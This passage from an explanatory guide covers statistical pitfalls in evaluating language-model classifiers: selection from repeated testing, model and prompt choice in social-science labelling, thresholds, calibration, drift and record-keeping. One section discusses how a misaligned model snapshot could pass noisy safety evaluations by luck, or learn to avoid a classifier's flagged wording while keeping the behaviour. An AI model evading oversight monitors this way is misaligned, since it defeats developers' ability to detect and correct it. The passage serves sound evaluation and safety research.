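Deußer and colleagues avoided the problem by freezing their questions before they used the test data. Šuppa and Kopčan disclose that they developed their question-rewriting program over several rounds on eight tasks, including the tasks' test data, and for this reason they recorded every test score they computed. They then ran the finished program on five more test sets, which they selected by a fixed rule. In both groups, the program closed a median of 72% of the gap between a plain prompt and the published method. The repeated testing therefore doesn't seem to have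 inflated the first result much, but the five new results ranged from 33% to 106%, and that spread could easily hide a moderate effect.

### Testing a model until it passes

In safety testing, developers can use repeated tests to select the model itself. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's shortform* that the Claude 4 system card describes running the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model during training and using the results to guide that training. To nostalgebraist, the developers seem to follow an unstated rule of continuing until enough of the evaluations pass, then releasing that snapshot. Such a rule guarantees that the released model passes most of the evaluations, but nostalgebraist doubts that it would prevent the release of a model with the kinds of misalignment they are meant to detect.

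With repeated testing, a misaligned snapshot could pass by luck alone. Suppose each misaligned snapshot has a 10% chance of passing a noisy test. If the developers test ten of them and the results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass.

Training on the results adds a second risk. If training steers the model away from whatever the classifier flags in the transcripts, the model may learn to avoid certain wording but keep the behaviour. The score would improve whether the behaviour changed or only the wording did. Testing with a different classifier and new scenarios, none of them used in training, would help to distinguish the two. nostalgebraist inferred the stopping rule, so the example shows what such a rule would do and is not evidence that Anthropic followed one.

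### When the choice of model and prompt decides a study's conclusion

Researchers often classify texts to compare two groups. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt changes the result of such a comparison. The paper uses "LLM hacking" to mean a wrong conclusion that comes from these choices, whether or not the researcher intended it.

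In one study, researchers took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and collected 13 million labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task. For each of 2,361 hypotheses, they ran the same regression twice, once with human labels and once with a model's. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of economically right-wing sentences than Labour manifestos. They counted the conclusion from the model's labels as wrong if those labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or showed one in the opposite direction.

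| Labels from | Difference found where there was none | Real difference missed | Direction reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. For GPT-4o it is (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2, or 31%. Even when GPT-4o detected a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

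A researcher can usually get the answer they want by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Much of this follows from the number of attempts. Eighteen models and five prompts make 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests of a difference that doesn't exist would produce at least one significant result 99% of the time. With only the seven best models, the share of nonexistent differences that came out significant at least once fell from 94.4% to 69.7%.

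The 26% for a single run of GPT-4o is more worrying, because the usual 5% significance level is supposed to keep such errors rare. Mistakes that are more common in one group can make the groups appear to differ, as with the judge that missed more fraud in Spanish than in English. Good accuracy only partly protects against wrong conclusions. On one task, Baumann and colleagues found combinations with an F1 of 93% that led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

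Some of these reversals are smaller than they sound. Results with p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 are nearly the same but fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, and error rates approached 70% for hypotheses near it. The human labels are also a sample, so the regression on them can be wrong about the wider population. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the risk of error fell as models improved, so current ones probably do better. But errors were still common when the human labels gave a clear answer, so borderline cases can't explain all of them.

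### Which remedies worked

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. Without a statistical correction, model labels gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases, even when combined with human labels. Using 100 human labels and no model labels lowered this to about 10%, so the researchers describe 100 human labels as outperforming 100,000 from a model.

That holds for false positives, but a method that detects very little will also produce few of them. Random labels had a false positive rate of only 8%. With 100 labels, 50 in each group, a difference must be about 28 percentage points, such as 36% against 64%, for a researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most real differences between groups of texts are smaller.

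The corrections that combine human and model labels, such as design-based supervised learning (described in the section on model judges), also reduced false positives, in one case to the intended 5% with 100 human labels. But they missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points, than mixing the labels without a correction. Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. Researchers who can afford only a handful of human labels may still do better by adding a strong model's labels.

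Choosing the model that best matched the human labels reduced the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. Prompt style (whether the prompt included examples, and whether it was brief or detailed) had little effect once accuracy was taken into account. It accounted for about 0.1% of the variation the researchers could explain.

Baumann and colleagues recommend guarding against deliberate manipulation by registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results of all of them. A reader learns much more from seeing that 17 of 20 combinations agree than from seeing a single p-value.

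### Choosing a threshold

A threshold is another choice that can change a score without any change in the model. If the probabilities are accurate, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two kinds of error. Flagging an item with probability p of being fraud risks a false alarm with probability 1 − p, and leaving it alone risks a miss with probability p. Flagging is cheaper when p × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm), so:

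threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a missed phishing email is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging an email is a 50% probability of phishing. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. *TypedBench* applied the 4.8% threshold to Jev's answers on 500 emails, about half of them legitimate, and flagged 498. Jev ranked phishing emails above legitimate ones almost perfectly, but it gave nearly all the legitimate ones a phishing probability above 4.8%.

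An arbitrary threshold of 0.5 can also be too high. In the prompt-injection test from the first section, Jev ranked the attacks well but caught only half of them at that threshold. On the eight datasets where Deußer and colleagues asked a single yes/no question per item, Jev's average probability of "yes" was 0.465, while 51.8% of the true answers were "yes". Many positives therefore fell just short of 0.5.

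When Jev answered many yes/no questions about the same text, it erred in the opposite direction. Its average probability was 0.209, but only 4.1% of the answers were "yes". Jev answers each question separately, so it can't take into account that a comment rarely expresses more than one or two of the 28 emotions.

Deußer and colleagues then chose a threshold for each question on 1,000 examples from outside the test data, trying every value in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one with the best F1. These are some of Jev's results on the test data:

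| Task | F1 at 0.5 | F1 at the chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair clauses in terms of service (UNFAIR-ToS) | 0.499 | 0.748 |
| 28 emotions in online comments | 0.243 | 0.353 |
| Attempts to jailbreak a chatbot | 0.717 | 0.833 |
| Toxic messages to a chatbot | 0.786 | 0.793 |
| Void clauses in German contracts | 0.204 | 0.204 |

(The first row pools all clause types before calculating F1, and the second averages F1 over the emotions.) A comparison at a threshold of 0.5 would have badly understated how well Jev can identify unfair clauses. But no threshold can correct a poor ranking, and on the German contracts Jev gave a void clause a higher probability than a valid one only 78% of the time.

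A developer can also fit a threshold too closely to the data. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold that worked best for jailbreaks on the 1,000 examples lowered F1 on the test data from 0.743 to 0.726. The risk is greater with fewer positives. Suppose the fraud developer has 20 positives and sets the threshold just low enough to flag all of them. Recall on those 20 is then 100%, but on new conversations of the same kind it will average 95%, with a 5% chance of being below 86%.

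A classifier's probabilities can be used to pass the items it is least confident about to someone else. Šuppa and Kopčan looked for a confidence level above which Jev would be as accurate as the published method. They chose the level on a random half of each test set, scored the other half, and repeated this 50 times. Jev was less accurate than the published method overall on six test sets. On three of them, a level worked in most repetitions and left Jev answering 41% to 87% of the items. On the other three, no level was high enough.

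Jev's probabilities also have only two decimal places, which matters when errors are rare but serious. Šuppa and Kopčan tried to use Jev in place of a method that lists possible intents for each customer request and guarantees that the right one is on the list 99% of the time. Jev's first choice was right on 92.6% of the requests. But for 1.8% of the requests used to set up the guarantee, it gave the right intent a probability of exactly zero. Only lists containing every intent could meet the guarantee, and those were useless.

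### Calibration error and its noise floor

The usual measure of how far probabilities are from the truth is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by their stated probability, often 15 bins of equal width. In each bin, the tester compares the average probability with the share of answers that were right, then averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

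ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |share right − average probability|

Suppose a classifier gives 60 answers with a probability of 0.95 and 40 with a probability of 0.70. It gets 54 of the first group right (90%) and 30 of the second (75%). It is overconfident by 5 points in the first bin and underconfident by 5 points in the second, so the ECE is 0.05. Comparing only the average probability (85%) with the overall accuracy (84%) would show a gap of just 1 point, because the two errors partly cancel out.

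Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would typically have an ECE above zero on 100 answers, because of chance. If each answer in a bin of 40 has a 70% chance of being right, the share that are right will differ from 70% by about 5.8 percentage points on average. In the bin of 60, the average gap would be about 2.2 points. Weighting these gaps by bin size gives an ECE of about 0.037. The measured ECE of 0.05 is only 1.4 times this noise floor.

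*TypedBench* estimates the floor by simulation. It keeps the model's probabilities, draws right and wrong answers at random as if those probabilities were true, calculates the ECE, and averages over 200 draws. A calibrated model's measured ECE should be about equal to the floor, though chance can push it to about 1.5 times the floor. With 500 items, the floors ranged from 0.002, where the model was nearly certain of every answer, to 0.049, where it spread its probability over several levels. An ECE of 0.04 could therefore be 20 times the floor or below it. Jev's measured ECE was 2.2 times the floor on ticket priority and 4.3 times the floor on phishing.

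A model's calibration error can change in direction as well as size from one dataset to another. Jev was underconfident on *TypedBench*'s main questions, but in tests by Deußer and colleagues the same version was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets where it chose from a list of options. Its ECE was 0.028 over all those answers together, but 0.279 on the dataset with six emotions. A vendor's statement that a model "is calibrated" is therefore little help to someone with a new question.

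One common correction, temperature scaling, uses a single number T fitted on labelled examples:

new P(answer k) = P(k)^(1/T) / sum over all answers j of P(j)^(1/T)

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. The best value for Jev on ticket priority was 0.66, which turns probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 into 0.89 and 0.11. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Šuppa and Kopčan fitted a temperature on 400 items and lowered Jev's ECE from 0.206 to 0.048. The temperature is fitted to one question, so a developer who rewrites the question should fit it again.

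### When using the probabilities costs more

*TypedBench* also compared two ways of acting on a model's output. For ticket priority, the penalty was 2 for each level too low and 1 for each level too high. The first policy took the model's top answer. The second used all the probabilities to pick the level with the lowest expected penalty. If the probabilities are accurate, the second policy can't do worse on average.

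| Model | Cost per 10,000 tickets, top answer | Cost per 10,000 tickets, lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Kev-9B | 4,780 | 7,960 |
| Kev-4B | 8,980 | 5,000 |
| Kev-0.8B | 13,580 | 9,860 |

For the two most accurate models, using the probabilities made the results worse. For example, if Jev gives level 2 a probability of 0.62 and level 3 a probability of 0.38, choosing level 2 has an expected loss of 0.76 (0.38 × 2) and choosing level 3 has an expected loss of 0.62, so the policy raises the ticket to level 3. But if Jev is underconfident and level 2 is right in 90% of such cases, the true expected losses are 0.20 for level 2 and 0.90 for level 3. Most of the tickets that the policy moved had been at the right level before.

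The two smaller models were wrong so often that raising doubtful tickets avoided many expensive errors. The result for Jev is fairly reliable for these tickets, with a 95% interval of 600 to 2,040 for the added cost, but the tickets come from only 15 templates. A developer can make the same comparison on the development set by adding up what each policy would have cost. This requires no new labels and measures what the developer cares about more directly than the ECE does.

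### Running the same test again

Developers who use a hosted model can get a different score without changing anything. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent the same requests to Jev twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed, or 2.7%. Nearly all the changes were in low-confidence answers.

On a test of 200 yes/no items, that would mean about five changed labels. Some changes would make right answers wrong and others would make wrong answers right, so the score would typically move by about 1 point. If a developer runs two prompts once each and sees a 1-point difference, this random variation may be the only cause. Running each prompt several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise from the model, but not the noise from having only 200 items.

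A vendor can also replace the model behind the same name. Deußer and colleagues requested a specific version, jev-1.13.0, for every question, which prevents this as long as the vendor keeps that version available and unchanged. *TypedBench* adds a check at the start of each session with the hosted model by running a fixed set of 200 items, which produce 1,100 answers, and comparing the answers with those from the last accepted run. If the answers have drifted, it never combines results from before and after the drift. The check found no drift during the study.

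Comparing old answers with new ones needs no labels, but the developer has to know how many answers normally change between runs. At a rate of 2.7%, about 30 of 1,100 answers would change between two runs of the same model, and more than about 41 would be unusual if the changes were independent. An update that altered 5% of the answers would change about 55, which would stand out. With only 200 answers, the same update would change about 10 instead of the normal 5 or so, which could easily be chance. The check also can't detect changes in how the model treats kinds of input that aren't in the fixed set.

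Choosing questions well could reduce the number needed for such checks. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) took 192 models' answers on eight safety benchmarks and fitted the kind of curves described in the section on label errors. For several benchmarks, they could estimate a model's full score from about ten questions, each chosen based on the previous answers. They also found that the method can detect when the model behind an interface has changed.

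If a check shows a change, the old accuracy figure, threshold and temperature no longer apply. A new version may rank conversations just as well but give them all lower probabilities, so the old threshold misses fraud it used to catch.

### What to record

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), a set of recommendations, explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations. The claim is only as sound as those evaluations. Readers can judge a claim about a model's safety or a classifier's accuracy only if the evaluators describe what they did.

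| What to record | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|
| The full definition, with its version and date | See whether it fits the reader's own purpose |
| Where the items came from and each one's chance of selection | Judge which data the score applies to, and recalculate precision for another prevalence |
| Who or what supplied the labels, what they could see and how often they agreed | Estimate the effect of wrong or disputed labels |
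| Every prompt, model and threshold tried, with its score | Allow for selection |
| The exact model version, settings and dates | Notice when the result is out of date |
| Every raw response, with its probabilities | Try other thresholds and measures without running the model again |

Developers most easily lose the information in the fourth row, because failed prompts seem worthless once a better one exists. A log that automatically saves each prompt and its score prevents this. Baumann and colleagues also ask researchers to explain how they chose the final version.

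A document linked to Anthropic's grants for wellbeing research recommends that when a model grades the answers, researchers compare its grades with those of human experts and report how often they agree. It also suggests grading with a different model from the one being tested and having a person read a sample of the transcripts.

Raw responses are especially valuable for hosted models. Jev doesn't always return the same label for the same request, so nobody can reproduce Šuppa and Kopčan's scores exactly by running their test again, but anyone with the recorded responses can recalculate them. Deußer and colleagues published their responses, so a reader who dislikes the threshold of 0.5 can try another one without running the model again.

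A company that can't publish its private conversations can keep the complete record for its own auditors and publish the definition, the sampling method, the number of prompts tried, and the two-by-two table for each prompt. Šuppa and Kopčan plan something similar for datasets whose licences restrict sharing. They plan to release row identifiers, digital fingerprints of the texts, and scripts for rebuilding the test set, so that anyone with access to the original data can confirm that they are testing on the same items.
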